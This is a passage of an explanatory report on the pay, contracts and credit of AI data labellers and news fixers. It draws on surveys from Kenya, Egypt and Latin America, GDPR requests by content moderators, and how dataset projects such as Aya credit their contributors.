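The Kenyan survey that WageIndicator and the Data Labelers Association ran in 2026 shows how much an assessment of pay depends on the standard used to judge it. They collected 57 anonymous responses shortly after Meta ended its contract with Sama, which left more than 1,000 workers without jobs. The respondents were about 27 years old on average, and most had a bachelor's degree. In the month before the survey, women earned an average of 21,850 shillings (about $169) from their main platform or outsourcing firm, and men earned 26,107 shillings (about $202).

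After adjusting for hours, WageIndicator found that 94% of the women and 72% of the men earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs. Only two in ten men and none of the women reached the Living Tariff, and most of those men were outliers who worked very long hours. Whether most of the workers count as underpaid therefore depends on the benchmark, and a client and a union could each accurately cite a different one.

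Women met the minimum wage more often than men, although they took home less. Men probably worked more hours at lower hourly rates, and some reported up to 229 paid hours in the month. Women also spent an average of 20 hours a month on unpaid activities, which in the survey included dealing with potential clients, administration and training. Counting those hours would lower the pay of a woman who earned the average amount in a 45-hour week from about 112 shillings an hour to 102, or from 87 to 79 US cents.

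With 57 respondents, replacing just a few could noticeably change any of these percentages. The respondents also volunteered during mass layoffs, through an association that campaigns for better pay. The result on living costs is still hard to dismiss, because so few people came close to passing. It also fits what Ephantus Kanyugi, the association's vice-president, hears from members, one of whom earned less than $300 a month from three jobs combined.

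### Egypt: a decent hourly rate and very few hours

*Data Work in Egypt* (Raymond, Neveux and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger sample. The researchers posted a 133-question survey in Arabic as a task on the platforms Microworkers and Clickworker between May and September 2024, and got 639 complete responses. The following year they held focus groups, including four on payment. Respondents earned an average of $58.76 a month from platforms, while Egypt's minimum wage was about $147.

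Raymond and colleagues, however, put average hourly pay at $1.22, slightly above the national average of $1.01. Dividing monthly earnings by the 12.3 hours a week that people spent on platforms gives about $1.10, still above the national figure. So the monthly total is low mainly because people work few hours. At $1.22 an hour, a worker would need about 28 hours a week to reach the minimum wage, and many complained that the supply of tasks was unreliable.

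Averages also overstate what the typical worker here earns. Nearly half of those who reported their earnings had made less than $30 in the previous month, while about 4% had made more than $300. When Raymond and colleagues grouped people by how much their income varied over three months, the group with extreme swings was the largest, though they counted any missing month as zero, which may exaggerate the swings. Nearly half of the respondents had another job, and for them $30 may be a welcome extra, but three-quarters of respondents said they depended on platforms to pay their bills.

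It is less clear whether pay has fallen. Raymond and colleagues compare their $1.22 with an average of $4.43 for developing countries, from a 2018 report by the International Labour Organization (ILO). Tubaro and colleagues cite the same ILO research for averages of $4.70 in North America, $3.00 in Europe and Central Asia, and $1.33 in Africa. An average of $4.43 for developing countries is hard to reconcile with those numbers and may be a worldwide figure. Compared with the African average, Egyptian pay looks roughly flat since 2018, which would mean it has fallen after inflation.

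One Egyptian worker claimed that a task paying $20 in Egypt would pay $450 overseas. That is one person's claim, but pay differences between countries on the same platforms are well documented. Tubaro and colleagues attribute them partly to heavier competition among workers in poorer countries and partly to clients reserving some of the best-paid tasks for people in places such as North America.

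### Argentina, Brazil and Venezuela

Tubaro and colleagues gave the same questionnaire to 220 workers in Argentina and 214 in Venezuela in 2021–22, and to 477 in Brazil in 2023. They recruited mainly through Microworkers and paid people to respond. No one knows the full population of platform workers, so the results may not be representative, but using the same method in each country makes them easier to compare.

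| | Argentina | Brazil | Venezuela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average monthly earnings from data work | $83 | $112 | $70 |
| Local comparison, per month | $614 (average for registered employees) | $524 (average income) | $138 (average wage) |
| Data work as a share of that | 14% | 21% | 51% |
| Data work is the main source of income | 31% | 34% | 75% |
| Earnings go on necessities | 20% | 34% | 68% |

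Venezuelans earned the least in dollars but the most relative to local wages. They were also the most likely to need the money for necessities, so comparing pay with local wages is not enough to show which workers had the best deal. In Argentina most workers treated data work as a supplement, and more than half saved what they earned. Brazilians averaged about 15.5 hours a week on platforms, which makes their pay roughly $1.67 an hour. In all three countries workers could earn very little or nothing in a month, and in Argentina about a third earned close to zero.

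The way workers receive their pay affects its value, as in Gaza, though sometimes the effect is in their favour. In 2022 Argentina's financial exchange rate was on average 98% above the official one, so workers who could keep dollars out of the official system got almost twice as many pesos. Doing so required digital wallets, cryptocurrency and informal money changers. In Egypt, 120 respondents could get their money only through unofficial intermediaries in the United Arab Emirates. To find out what its workers really receive, a client has to ask how much local currency they end up with after fees.

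### Specialists and advertised rates

Advertised pay for specialist AI trainers looks much higher than pay for other data work. In late 2025 Outlier listed work at $30 to $50 an hour for experts in biology, Malay or coding in Spanish, as Rojas reported for AFP in *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain*. But these rates, like the $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, are only offers, and language specialists on Outlier who estimated their actual pay put it at around $4 or $5 an hour. For $30 to shrink to $4, a worker would have to work seven and a half hours for every hour paid, so those specialists probably started with much lower rates. Anyone comparing offers can get a better idea of real pay by asking what people on the project earned last month and how many hours they worked in total.

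### Day rates and piece rates

A day rate protects a fixer from delays that aren't her fault. If an official keeps the crew waiting until evening, she still earns her fee. A labeller on a piece rate loses pay when the connection is slow, the queue is empty or a reviewer rejects good work. Boris in Yaoundé makes 500 francs for four hours' work, or about 19 euro cents an hour.

Rejected tasks and unpaid searching can cut hourly pay well below what the task rate suggests. Suppose a worker gets 25 cents a task, the most that Oskarina Fuentes earns on her platforms, and needs three minutes for each. If the client accepts everything, the worker makes $5 an hour. If it rejects one task in five, she makes $4. If she also spends an unpaid hour looking for tasks for every four hours of labelling, she makes $3.20. Only the 25-cent rate comes from a real worker, and the other figures are assumed. But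 clients do reject tasks in ways that seem arbitrary, and Raymond and colleagues want platforms to limit clients' freedom to reject work.

Some piece rates are so low that workers earn very little even when none of their work is rejected. Specialised sites pay between $0.50 and $1.50 for solving 1,000 captchas, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from bots. At ten seconds per captcha, that is 18 to 54 cents an hour. Kanyugi told WageIndicator about a platform that offered 30 cents for 1,000 tasks.

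But a fixed daily fee isn't enough by itself. For the Kenyan students who label videos for Chinese companies, the lowest fee that The Decoder reported was 700 shillings ($5.42), or about 45 cents an hour over a 12-hour shift. A student who met the quota of 26,000 videos for that fee would classify about 48 videos for each cent. The quota brings back the pressure of a piece rate. A Mexican fixer on the recommended terms gets a higher fee, and she also gets overtime after nine hours and has no quota of interviews. Data workers would need all of these protections, plus pay for tests and training, to get what a good day rate gives a fixer.

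### Have pay floors for data work held?

Two companies have described something like a pay floor. Anthropic told Rojas that it requires data labellers to be paid at least $16 an hour, almost the same as the Mexican minimum for an entire nine-hour day. Scale AI said its hourly rates equal or exceed the minimum wage wherever it operates. OpenAI said it has strict rules on fair compensation for its subcontractors but gave no figure.

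Anthropic's figure of $16 an hour is high enough that it is easy to check whether workers in a poor country receive it. For a 45-hour week it comes to about $3,100 a month, or 15 times what men in the Kenyan survey earned on average. But no published payslips or audit appear to show labellers receiving it. In its brief statement to AFP, the company also did not specify how its suppliers must count hours or whether the $16 applies in every country. OpenAI's contracts with Sama show that a client can pay several times the worker's hourly wage, so a pay floor has to apply to what the worker receives.

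Scale AI's promise is harder to reconcile with Rojas's report that Remotasks pays about one US cent for tasks that can take several hours. Both accounts could be sincere if the company greatly underestimates how long tasks take. When pay is per task, a minimum hourly rate depends on an estimate of how long the task takes. A client can test that estimate only by logging the hours of real workers, including slow ones.

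The law does little to guarantee minimum pay in the two African countries with recent pay surveys. Many of the Kenyan respondents earned at least a minimum wage, but the law did not require it for their work. Egypt's 2025 labour law leaves platform workers outside its minimum-wage guarantees, according to Raymond and colleagues. For now, minimum pay in data work is mostly set by agreement between a developer and its suppliers. The best evidence that workers had received it would be payslips and complete time records from the suppliers' lowest-paid workers.

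## Writing the contract and getting the worker paid

Once a client and a worker have agreed on a rate, the worker still has to collect it. When Plaut and Klein asked fixers about times when someone had broken their trust, nearly all the examples concerned money. On websites where fixers and journalists meet, fixers most often discussed how easy and reliable it was to get paid. A good written contract would prevent some of these problems. Many data workers have already signed a contract, but its terms are often the problem.

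### What a fixer's contract should settle

Late payment is probably the easiest problem to prevent. Nejc Trušnovec, a fixer in Slovenia, told Plaut and Klein that he had to pursue clients for payment half the time, often for months. Once he waited almost half a year after journalists had told him the money would come the following week. His clients forgot, or emailed an accountant and didn't follow up, but they don't seem to have denied owing the money. So the contract should set a payment date and name a person for the fixer to chase. In *Recommendations for working with local journalists/fixers*, a list compiled with editors, reporters and fixers, Klein's Global Reporting Centre asks newsrooms to appoint such a person. New York City's *Model Contract Freelance* (2025) has a space for that person's name.

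The contract should also specify the method of payment and a currency that suits the fixer. Frontline Freelance Mexico's *Fixing Journalism* (2022), the guide that proposed the $150 floor, recommends paying in cash at the end of the production, which avoids delays and transfer fees. A client that can't pay cash should at least tell the fixer before the job starts which invoices and tax documents its finance department will need.

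Clients should pay hotels and other production costs directly. Some expect the fixer to pay first and claim the money back, which in effect makes the fixer lend money to a foreign news organisation. Four nights in a $100 hotel cost more than many Mexican journalists earn in a month.

A contract should pay for preparation even if the client cancels, because a fixer may have done much of her work by then. Melissa, an independent journalist, told Frontline Freelance Mexico about a documentary producer who wanted to film a murdered woman's autopsy. Melissa offered an interview with a survivor of gender violence instead. The producers agreed, then cancelled because it wasn't sensational enough. Melissa received nothing and had damaged her relationship with the survivor. Such a contract would have covered her time, though not the lost trust. It should also state the rate for preparation, since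 a client may undervalue that work, like the one who offered Vudi Xhymshiti 20%. He told the Reuters Institute that researching a story and arranging meetings before a crew arrives is a full working day.

Scope and hours need to be in writing because both tend to grow. A Swedish radio reporter who already knew her story needed only contacts and a schedule from Andalusia Soloff, the co-founder of Frontline Freelance Mexico. An Italian television journalist had general themes but no angles or locations, so Soloff helped develop the stories and told him this made her the local producer. If a job expands after the fixer has signed, the Global Reporting Centre wants the client to amend the contract and adjust the pay. Beauregard Tromp, who convenes an African conference on investigative journalism, told GIJN that a basic contract is enough but should specify when the fixer is available, since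 journalists also work outside office hours.

Vitalo Angula, a Namibian journalist who has worked as a fixer for the BBC and Voice of America, lost work before there was any contract. He told Nieman Reports that five times correspondents promised to hire him, got information about the story from him, and later came back to report it with someone else. A contract for the assignment would have come too late. He would have needed to get a short agreement to pay for the initial research, or to withhold names and contacts until the client had signed. Either could lose him work, because a correspondent who is only exploring an idea may call another journalist instead.

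### Collecting from a client abroad

Emmanuel Dogbevi, the Ghanaian editor, doubts that a fixer in Africa can do much when a foreign client breaks a contract. The client lives elsewhere, and the contract may require disputes to be heard in European courts. "In the end, you depend on the person's honesty," he told GIJN. A lawyer in Paris or New York would also probably cost more than the $450 a fixer would earn for three days at the Mexican minimum.

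Standard templates don't remove the difficulty. The ACOS Alliance, a coalition of news organisations and freelancers' groups, publishes a model agreement in English and Arabic. According to its *Contracts Resource*, lawyers reviewed the English version only under New York law and the Arabic version only under the law of the United Arab Emirates. The alliance chose the Emirates largely because many media organisations have offices there. Suing where the client has offices may make a judgment easier to collect, but a fixer in Accra would first have to find a lawyer in Dubai.

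A more practical answer is to reduce the amount at risk. Some freelancers recommend partial payment in advance or "milestone" payments tied to particular tasks, GIJN reports. Suppose a fixer does two days of preparation and three days of shooting at $150 a day:

- if the client pays everything after publication, she can lose $750
- if it pays half in advance, she can lose $375
- if it pays for the preparation before flying in and for each shooting day that evening, she can lose at most $300, and only $150 once the crew has arrived

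Paying in advance puts some risk on the client. The journalists in the Panjshir valley who found that their fixer barely spoke English would have been worse off if they had done so. Paying in stages divides the risk more evenly and is probably easier for an unknown fixer to ask for. No one seems to have recorded whether fixers who insist on it lose fewer fees.

An agency such as Xhymshiti's could refuse to supply anyone else to a client with unpaid bills, which is a more credible threat than a lawsuit over $450. But he asks his producers to unite against lower offers, and he gave no example of recovering an overdue fee. A fixer who works through an agency also needs to know whether it will pay her if the client doesn't, because otherwise she will have to chase the agency for her fee instead of the client.

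Dogbevi's objection applies most to clients who refuse to pay. It applies less to clients like Trušnovec's, who needed a payment date and a reminder more than a court ruling. Written terms can also help a fixer decide whether to take a job. In the Reynolds Journalism Institute's *Building equitable freelance contracts*, the ACOS Alliance's director argues that a freelancer who can't negotiate at least knows what she is "walking into". But the Global Reporting Centre's list names no newsroom that has adopted it, so there is no before-and-after record to show that better contracts got fixers paid sooner.

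### How moderators obtained their own contracts

Some data workers can't check their terms because they never received a copy. Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions*, used European data-protection law to obtain the documents. Five former workers were co-researchers, three from the outsourcing firm Teleperformance in Kenya and two from Sama. The study lists the Sama workers under Nigeria, but their files contain work permits and contracts with Sama's Kenyan company, so they probably worked in Kenya.

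Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to a copy of the personal data that an organisation holds about them, which can include a contract or payslip. Article 12 gives the organisation one month to respond, or up to three in complex cases, and Article 20 lets people have their data in a machine-readable form. Tighanimine and colleagues argue that workers outside Europe can use these rights if their employer is established in the European Union or moves personal data in or out of it. Teleperformance has its headquarters in Paris, and Sama has offices in the Netherlands. Both companies first replied that Kenyan law applied, then handed over some documents when the workers insisted. No court ruled on whether the GDPR applied, so another employer could still contest it.

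The workers began by reading the companies' privacy policies and listing the data they knew their employers had collected. With legal help from the Swiss organisation PersonalData.IO, each worker asked the company to confirm that it held data on them, then sent a longer request for specific categories. They followed up as many as three times. The process ran from November 2024 to March 2025. Sama accepted requests by email, but Teleperformance required an online form, with replies coming from a no-reply address, and one set of instructions contained a broken link.

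Teleperformance sent one worker a contract and an offer letter, another an appointment letter, and the third no contract. It sent all three a link to their payslips, but two no longer had a login and the other couldn't download them. Sama sent far more, including contracts and non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) for both workers. One NDA was missing its second page, which held clauses 4 to 11 of 17, and the worker got the full text only after asking again.

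The documents contained little about the actual work. One moderator whom Teleperformance hired as a "Swahili customer representative grade A" had expected to translate. Sama's job description for one employee did not use the words "content moderation" or mention disturbing material. Teleperformance's contracts set a week of 45 to 48 hours and allowed managers to require more. Sama's contracts required staff to work at other times "as may be necessary" without extra pay. Sama renewed one worker's contract twice for a year each time, then for one week, and then extended it by three months.

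The contracts only partly settled pay. Basic monthly salaries at Teleperformance were 30,000 and 36,000 shillings. Both companies offered bonuses of up to 20% of gross monthly pay for meeting targets that the contracts didn't specify. The lower-paid worker could receive up to 6,000 shillings a month in bonuses but couldn't calculate whether the company owed it. Some workers said they had met their targets and never received a bonus.

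Sama's NDAs defined confidential information so broadly that it covered employee information and anything related to the company's operations. A worker could therefore break the agreement by discussing her own hours or performance standards. The duty lasted for five years after the contract ended, and Sama could ask a court both to award it money and to order her to stop speaking. An AI developer has good reasons to protect its users' posts and its unreleased products, but those reasons don't apply to a moderator's working hours.

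A sample of five people, all of whom had already spoken publicly about their work, can't show how common these clauses are. But the documents are better evidence of the terms than memory, and other workers whose employers have European operations can use the same method. They should ask early, because companies may delete records. Teleperformance told one worker that Kenyan law required it to keep employment data for five years, but told another that it had deleted attendance records and performance reviews. Companies may also fail to answer requests. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *On 27 October 2026 privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints*, reports that the complaints about Scale AI's Outlier platform partly allege that it did not honour workers' requests for their data.

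### Terms that platforms and their clients set

For platform workers, the contract is usually a set of conditions they accept when they sign up. *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, Silva's analysis for the Dutch research organisation SOMO, uses public sources to trace the suppliers of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The five companies together use at least 30 intermediaries for data work, including platforms that pay only for tasks the client approves. One platform that Google used required workers to waive their right to take collective legal action, so each would have had to pursue a small claim alone. Dogbevi faced the same problem, but here the platform wrote it into its terms.

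Large clients could demand better conditions. Amazon recommends data-work suppliers to customers through its cloud marketplace, and screens the suppliers for cybersecurity, technology controls and whether their employees sign NDAs. Silva found no indication that the screening covers labour conditions. Amazon replied that its supply chain standards apply to all suppliers and require them to treat workers with dignity and respect. Even if that is so, a supplier apparently doesn't have to prove that it pays its workers on time before it can enter the marketplace.

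A client can also end the work faster than any worker's contract allows for. In 2024, Google announced that it was ending its contract with Appen, a data-work company that got about 30% of its revenue from Google. Appen then cut at least 100 direct employees, and no figure exists for how many freelancers lost tasks. A year earlier, US workers on the Google project had won a raise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. Google said it wanted to improve efficiency, and the timing alone doesn't show that the raise was the reason.

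### Where the two kinds of contract fail

Fixers mostly suffer from informal agreements and slow payment, while data workers more often suffer from detailed terms that somebody else has written. Both do unpaid preparation. For labellers this means entrance tests and training, including in the United States, where AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* lists unpaid training time among data workers' problems. The fixers' rule is easy to apply here. The client should pay for a test whether or not the worker passes or ever gets a task. A platform that says it can't afford to pay every applicant can test fewer people, and having to pay them would discourage it from recruiting thousands for whom it has no work.

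Journalism also has a partial remedy for rejected work. One option in ACOS Alliance's *Form of Freelance Publishing Agreement* lets the client reject a freelancer's work for any reason within 15 days, but the client must then pay a "kill fee", a reduced sum for work it doesn't use. For the labeller whose pay falls from $5 an hour to $4 when a client rejects one task in five, a kill fee of half the normal rate would restore 50 cents an hour. The deadline might help her more than the money, because she would know when her earnings were final. A platform would still need protection against people who submit random answers, so it could withhold the fee if it showed the worker what was wrong and let her appeal.

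Fixers keep their contacts and messages when a client disappears, but a labeller whose account is closed may lose her tasks and her records at once, as the former Teleperformance workers lost access to their payslips. Tighanimine and colleagues report that Scale AI stopped operating in Kenya and Nigeria without warning workers or paying them. A data worker's contract therefore needs a notice period, a date for the final payment, and copies that she can keep outside the company's system. Its NDA should let her disclose her own pay, hours and duties, so that she can show the contract to a lawyer, a union or an auditor.

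### Checking a contract from outside

A client's template reveals little about whether anyone follows it. An outsider can learn more by putting a few questions to several workers separately, including some who have left:

1. Can she produce a complete copy of her contract, and is she free to show it to an adviser?
2. Do the job title, duties and hours match what she did last week?
3. When was her last payment due, when did it arrive, and how much was left after fees?
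4. What did she receive for the last job that the client cancelled, or the last batch of work that it rejected?
5. Whom does she contact about missing money, and how long did that person take to resolve the last complaint?

The client's answers about money should match her payment records. If no worker can remember a cancelled job, a rejected batch or a late payment, the contract may be fair, but nobody has yet had to rely on it.

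## Giving credit and knowing when to withhold names

Contracts and payslips can prove what a worker did, but few people see them. A credit line is a public statement of who did the work, such as a byline, a "reporting contributed by" note, a film credit or a name in a dataset's author list. It costs the client almost nothing, and many workers want one, but for others being named is dangerous.

### What a credit line is worth

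Fixers get most of their work by word of mouth, so a fixer whose name never appears depends on old clients to recommend her. GIJN reports that foreign outlets often pick local journalists by searching for the bylines on their earlier stories, so a byline lets new clients find her without a recommendation.

Credit also affects who can win prizes. Andalusia Soloff of Frontline Freelance Mexico told GIJN about a European television journalist who hired her as a local producer and wanted to cover in one month every story she had done in a year. His reports won two awards in Europe, and her name was not in them.

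Employers use credit lines to judge their own staff too. Managers at the Wall Street Journal bring up bylines in performance reviews and disciplinary meetings, according to *Denying Credit Where it’s Due*, a post by IAPE, the union that represents the paper's journalists. Nieman Lab's *Credit where it’s due* describes how female researchers at Newsweek sued the magazine for sex discrimination in 1970. They had taken down reporters' copy by phone, cleaned it up and filled in missing facts, but only the male reporters' names appeared on the articles, and the magazine never promoted the women to staff writer.

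### What fixers said they wanted

In Plaut and Klein's 2016 survey, 60% of journalists said that fixers never or rarely get credit. Among fixers the figure was 67%, according to early results that Klein gave to Columbia Journalism Review. The two groups disagreed about much else, so the lack of credit they both reported is probably real.

Wishes varied more. Of the fixers, 48% always wanted public credit and 38% sometimes did, leaving about 14% who seldom or never did. Automatically naming every fixer would therefore go against the wishes of about half of them at least some of the time.

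The survey may also have missed some of the people who care most about credit. Borpujari, a journalist in Mumbai, has done fixing work but rejects the word "fixer". In *Who fixes, who reports?* (2016), she explained that she had trouble taking part because the questions were meant for "fixers" and "foreign correspondents". If others like her did not take part, demand for credit among local journalists could be higher than 48%.

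### When a name is dangerous

Many fixers told Plaut and Klein that even deserved credit may be unsafe for someone who stays behind after the story runs. Vania Pigeonutt, a reporter in the Mexican state of Guerrero, would like a byline for her fixing work. But she once worked for a foreign journalist who published photos showing the faces of children holding weapons. She says in Al Jazeera Journalism Review's *Is it time to ditch the word ‘fixer’?* that she had no say in it and was left to face the consequences. A byline would have publicly tied her to a decision she opposed.

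A fixer needs to know what a story contains before she can sensibly accept or refuse credit. Frontline Freelance Mexico recommends showing fixers the drafts of sensitive stories before publication, which is also the best time to ask about names. She may choose differently for the byline, a biography on the client's website and a later prize entry. If she is unsure, the client should leave her name out, because it can add her name later but can't recall every published copy.

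Anonymity protects fixers only from people who don't already know about them. Lenin Mosso, a photographer in Guerrero, met a hitman at a store to propose an interview that his foreign clients wanted. Mosso told the clients that if anything happened, the hitman knew where he lived. Leaving Mosso's name off the story would not have hidden him from the hitman.

A client that can't safely print a name can still say that a local journalist contributed. Even this may identify her in a town where only one reporter speaks English. A safer option is a signed letter describing her work, which she can show future clients in private.

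### The argument over the word "fixer"

Klein called Sanjay Jha a fixer while driving with him in Hyderabad. "What exactly am I fixing? Your toilet?" Jha replied. He had written and produced for leading Indian news organisations for nearly two decades, and he wanted to be called a journalist.

Others have made the same objection on behalf of the whole profession. When an American journalist asked an email group about "fixers in Taiwan", the Indian journalist Chitrangada Choudhury replied that colleagues in the Global South deserved a better word. She asked how often anyone had seen a reporter from the South travel north and use Western journalists as fixers. Pigeonutt prefers "local field producer", and Borpujari prefers "local colleague", which for her implies a joint byline. The Pulitzer Center, which funds reporting, now uses "local reporting partner" in its contracts and on its website.

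Frontline Freelance Mexico, which had 250 members in 2022, does not object to the word "fixer". Soloff dislikes it but says many of her colleagues are fine with it. Some alternatives would be inaccurate, because not all fixers are journalists. In Ukraine, teachers of Spanish and French took up the work.

A title can change how people treat the person who holds it. In 2014 a professor at a Californian journalism school hired Borpujari to help 15 students report from India. The professor knew that Borpujari was an established journalist but introduced her only as a fixer. The students ignored her suggestions and missed interviews she had arranged, which put her relationships with those people at risk. One student later told her how amazed they were to learn that she had been a guest journalist at The Boston Globe. The students might have been careless with anyone, but Borpujari thinks she couldn't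 get through to them because of the title.

But a respectful title does not guarantee credit or pay. The European journalist accepted that Soloff was a producer and still left her out of his reports. Borpujari admits she has travelled in rural Assam with local colleagues and given them neither a byline nor payment. The simplest policy is to ask each worker which title she wants, then use it in the contract, introductions and credit line.

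### Six conditions for calling a fixer a producer

Frontline Freelance Mexico cares less about the word than about who gets classed as what. Soloff told GIJN that Western newsrooms tend to see a brown local journalist as a fixer and a light-skinned one as a correspondent. The association's guide, which draws on interviews with 30 Mexican journalists, ties the role to tasks instead. A fixer translates, advises on security, handles logistics and access, and arranges interviews with people the client has already chosen. She should receive credit and pay as a producer or correspondent, and qualify for any prizes, if she does any one of the following:

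1. arranges interviews with her own sources or with people she has recommended
2. helps with the angle of the story
3. carries out a risk assessment
4. supplies photographs, video or drone footage
5. conducts an interview
6. coordinates the reporting team

A separate rule applies when a foreign outlet comes to repeat or expand a local reporter's published investigation. The outlet should credit her fully and cite her earlier stories, whatever her role in the new one.

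The first condition alone would reclassify a lot of ordinary fixing as producing. Khalid Waseem, the fixer in Pakistan who proposed several interviewees, would count as a producer. The third condition is hard to separate from the security advice that the guide lists among a fixer's normal tasks. A client who followed the guide honestly would probably hire few people as fixers, which may be the intention. But a client could avoid the first condition by asking a fixer for names informally and then claiming to have found them independently.

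The conditions are still more practical than asking who shaped the story. In Plaut and Klein's survey, 78% of fixers said they had questioned the editorial focus of a piece, while only 44% of journalists said a fixer had ever questioned theirs. Fixers and journalists are more likely to agree on who conducted an interview. But no news organisation appears to have adopted either the conditions or the association's $150 floor.

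### What newsrooms have changed

The Pulitzer Center encourages journalists who receive its grants to make their local partners co-grantees and to discuss in advance how they will share credit. It also puts the partners' biographies on its website if that is safe. Anyone can see these biographies, but the center has published no count of how many grantees follow its advice.

Unbias the News, a small outlet in Germany, has an editorial rule to credit everyone who works on a story. It told Al Jazeera Journalism Review that if it could do this, bigger organisations could too. That may be true, but 97% of its authors live in the countries they report from, so it probably needs few fixers and gives up little by naming them.

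Larger changes have come from staff. In 2022 the American broadcaster NPR agreed with its union to give standard credits to producers, researchers and editors, and presenters now read producers' names aloud at the end of programmes. The Markup, an American news site, lists everyone who worked on each article. Both reforms have put the names of previously uncredited people on the work. The Markup's list would include a fixer if it hired one, but NPR's rule, as Nieman Lab describes it, may not cover fixers.

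Prizes have helped a few individuals. The Kurt Schork Awards for international journalism have a category for fixers, which Kyaw Ye Lynn of Myanmar has won. Angel İstek Alcu, who worked in the Turkish city of Diyarbakir, received the Martin Adler Prize for freelancers in 2016. In their citation, the judges called her one of the fixers in the region whom visiting journalists trusted most. Borpujari objected that the judges were measuring a local journalist by her usefulness to foreigners.

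News organizations can also cut back on the credit they give. According to the union IAPE, Wall Street Journal editors told staff in 2025 that no story could carry more than three bylines and that taglines, the notes naming other contributors, would end. IAPE said that management had not shown employees the written order, and that the union had challenged similar limits in 2017, 2018 and 2020. This is only the union's account, and it concerns staff. But fixers are much more likely to be named in a tagline than in the first three bylines, so a rule aimed at staff reporters could remove the only credit a fixer would have received.

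IAPE advised reporters to keep writing the missing names into the stories they submit and to save a copy. A fixer could ask the correspondent for such a copy. It would be weaker than a published credit, but she could use it to show an editor that the correspondent had wanted to name her.

We don't know whether fixers in general get more credit than they did in 2016. Plaut and Klein took an increase in shared bylines as a sign that roles were changing but gave no figures, and nobody seems to have published a count since. A researcher could fairly easily search ten years of one newspaper's foreign coverage for contributor notes, but this would count only the names that got into print. The researcher would have to ask fixers how many names the paper had left out.

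### Has credit raised anyone's pay?

Alex Sujong Laughlin argues in the Nieman Lab article that credit is directly related to who earns more and who gets opportunities. Her argument is plausible, especially for staff whose managers count bylines, but she gives no data. The relationship could also exist because newsrooms name the people they already value and pay well.

For fixers, pay and credit have sometimes been substitutes. Stephen Franklin, a former foreign correspondent for the Chicago Tribune, always paid fixers above the standard rate in Central and South America, but none of his articles carried a shared byline. Ana P. Santos, a journalist in the Philippines, describes the high day rate in Al Jazeera Journalism Review as a salve for being invisible. When a European colleague asked why someone with her publications worked as a fixer, she said it paid a lot. If clients think the fee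 also compensates for invisibility, they may expect a discount when a fixer asks for a byline.

No study appears to have tested either idea. A useful one would compare each fixer's rates and number of assignments before and after their first byline. Until then, clients and workers should negotiate credit separately from pay, and clients shouldn't offer a byline in place of money.

### Why a byline doesn't transfer easily to data work

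Some data workers have already received that kind of offer. *Building Better* (Ousidhoum, Beloucif and Mohammad, 2024) surveyed 81 researchers and annotators who work on languages with little available data. More than 67% said that at least once they had not received proper credit. This figure isn't comparable with the fixers' 67%, because the survey counted payment as a form of credit. Some project leaders had told junior researchers that joining an online language community was prestigious and would look good on a CV. Some contributors were offered company merchandise for months of work.

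Even a client willing to give credit would find it harder to name data workers than fixers. A news story usually has a handful of contributors and a place to print their names. A Kenyan student who classifies videos will never be able to identify her work in the finished model, which may combine it with data from thousands of other people. Commercial datasets often have no public document that could name the workers, and non-disclosure agreements may stop them from claiming credit themselves.

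Research projects have another difficulty, because authorship requires a name while research ethics usually favours anonymity. *Considering Contribution Statements in Visualization and HCI Research* (2026) includes one author's account of turning down potential study participants who demanded authorship as a condition of taking part. He and his colleagues ask whether an hour's participation is worth authorship. The same doubt would apply to a labeller who spent an hour on a dataset, but not to one who spent six months on it.

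### Five ways to credit the people behind a dataset

Researchers who publish datasets have tried several approaches. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of very difficult questions for testing AI models. *Aya Dataset* (2024) contains prompts and answers in 65 languages. *AUTALIC* (2024) is a collection of text for detecting language that demeans autistic people. For *Reimagining Data Work* (2026), Gao, Cruxên and colleagues ran workshops where participants labelled news reports about feminicide, the killing of women because of their gender. *MedFabric* (2026) tests whether models can spot fabricated words in medical text.

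| | Who did the data work | Money | Public credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phan and colleagues | Nearly 1,000 subject experts, mostly academics | Prizes of $500 or $5,000 for the best 550 questions | Authorship for anyone with an accepted question |
| *Aya Dataset* | 2,997 registered volunteers | None | 33 authors, and a leaderboard for contributors |
| *AUTALIC* | Nine undergraduate volunteers | None | Authorship |
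| Gao and colleagues | 79 activists, journalists and researchers | Nothing for the first workshop, $60 to $100 for later ones, $40 to $190 for further labelling | Names in the acknowledgements |
| *MedFabric* | Three people with biomedical training | $50 an hour | None |

*Humanity's Last Exam* shows that a paper can credit a long list of people by name. One accepted question was enough to qualify for authorship, but authorship was optional, and many contributors stayed anonymous. The paper lists its authors in order of how many of their questions the organisers accepted.

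The terms suited academics much better than they would suit people who live on data work. The AI models failed about 13,000 questions, which then went to human reviewers, but the public set contains only 2,500. There were 550 prizes, so most of the accepted questions earned their writers authorship but no money. Boris, the student in Yaoundé, has to pay for his evening at the internet café, so authorship alone would help him less than it helps a professor with a salary.

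The organisers came from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, the company whose platform Remotasks pays Boris by the task. Scale AI has helped to publish a list of many hundreds of authors. Writing an original exam question takes more expertise than outlining a pedestrian, which could justify authorship for question writers and a lesser credit for labellers. But the number of names can't justify giving labellers no credit at all.

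### What the Aya volunteers received

Cohere For AI, the research lab that led Aya, began the project with a public call for volunteers. The call, *about aya* (2023), mentioned neither pay nor authorship. Contributors earned points on a public leaderboard, two for each original example and up to three for improving an existing one. Aya's *Language Ambassador Guide* encouraged the volunteer coordinators to thank people by name and celebrate milestones such as 500 contributions. The organisers also posted gifts to committed volunteers, but they couldn't ship any to Somalia or Yemen, and sending one T-shirt to Palestine would have cost $294.

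The dataset paper has 33 authors, equal to about 1.1% of the number of registered contributors. The companion paper, *Aya Model* by Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues, has 17. A short author list is defensible because many volunteers submitted only one or two items. But one person did all the Zulu work and another did all the Sindhi work, and in each of 12 languages, the five most active people produced everything. Thanking "2,997 collaborators" gives someone who produced all of a language's data the same credit as someone who used the website once.

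Counting contributions would have fixed that problem but given credit regardless of quality. One volunteer misunderstood what a prompt was and submitted 3,684 items in three languages, enough to pass almost any numerical threshold. Halfway through, the organisers introduced a score based on reviews by other volunteers, so that the leaderboard also reflected quality. Any rule for authorship would need a similar check.

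### Deciding who qualifies

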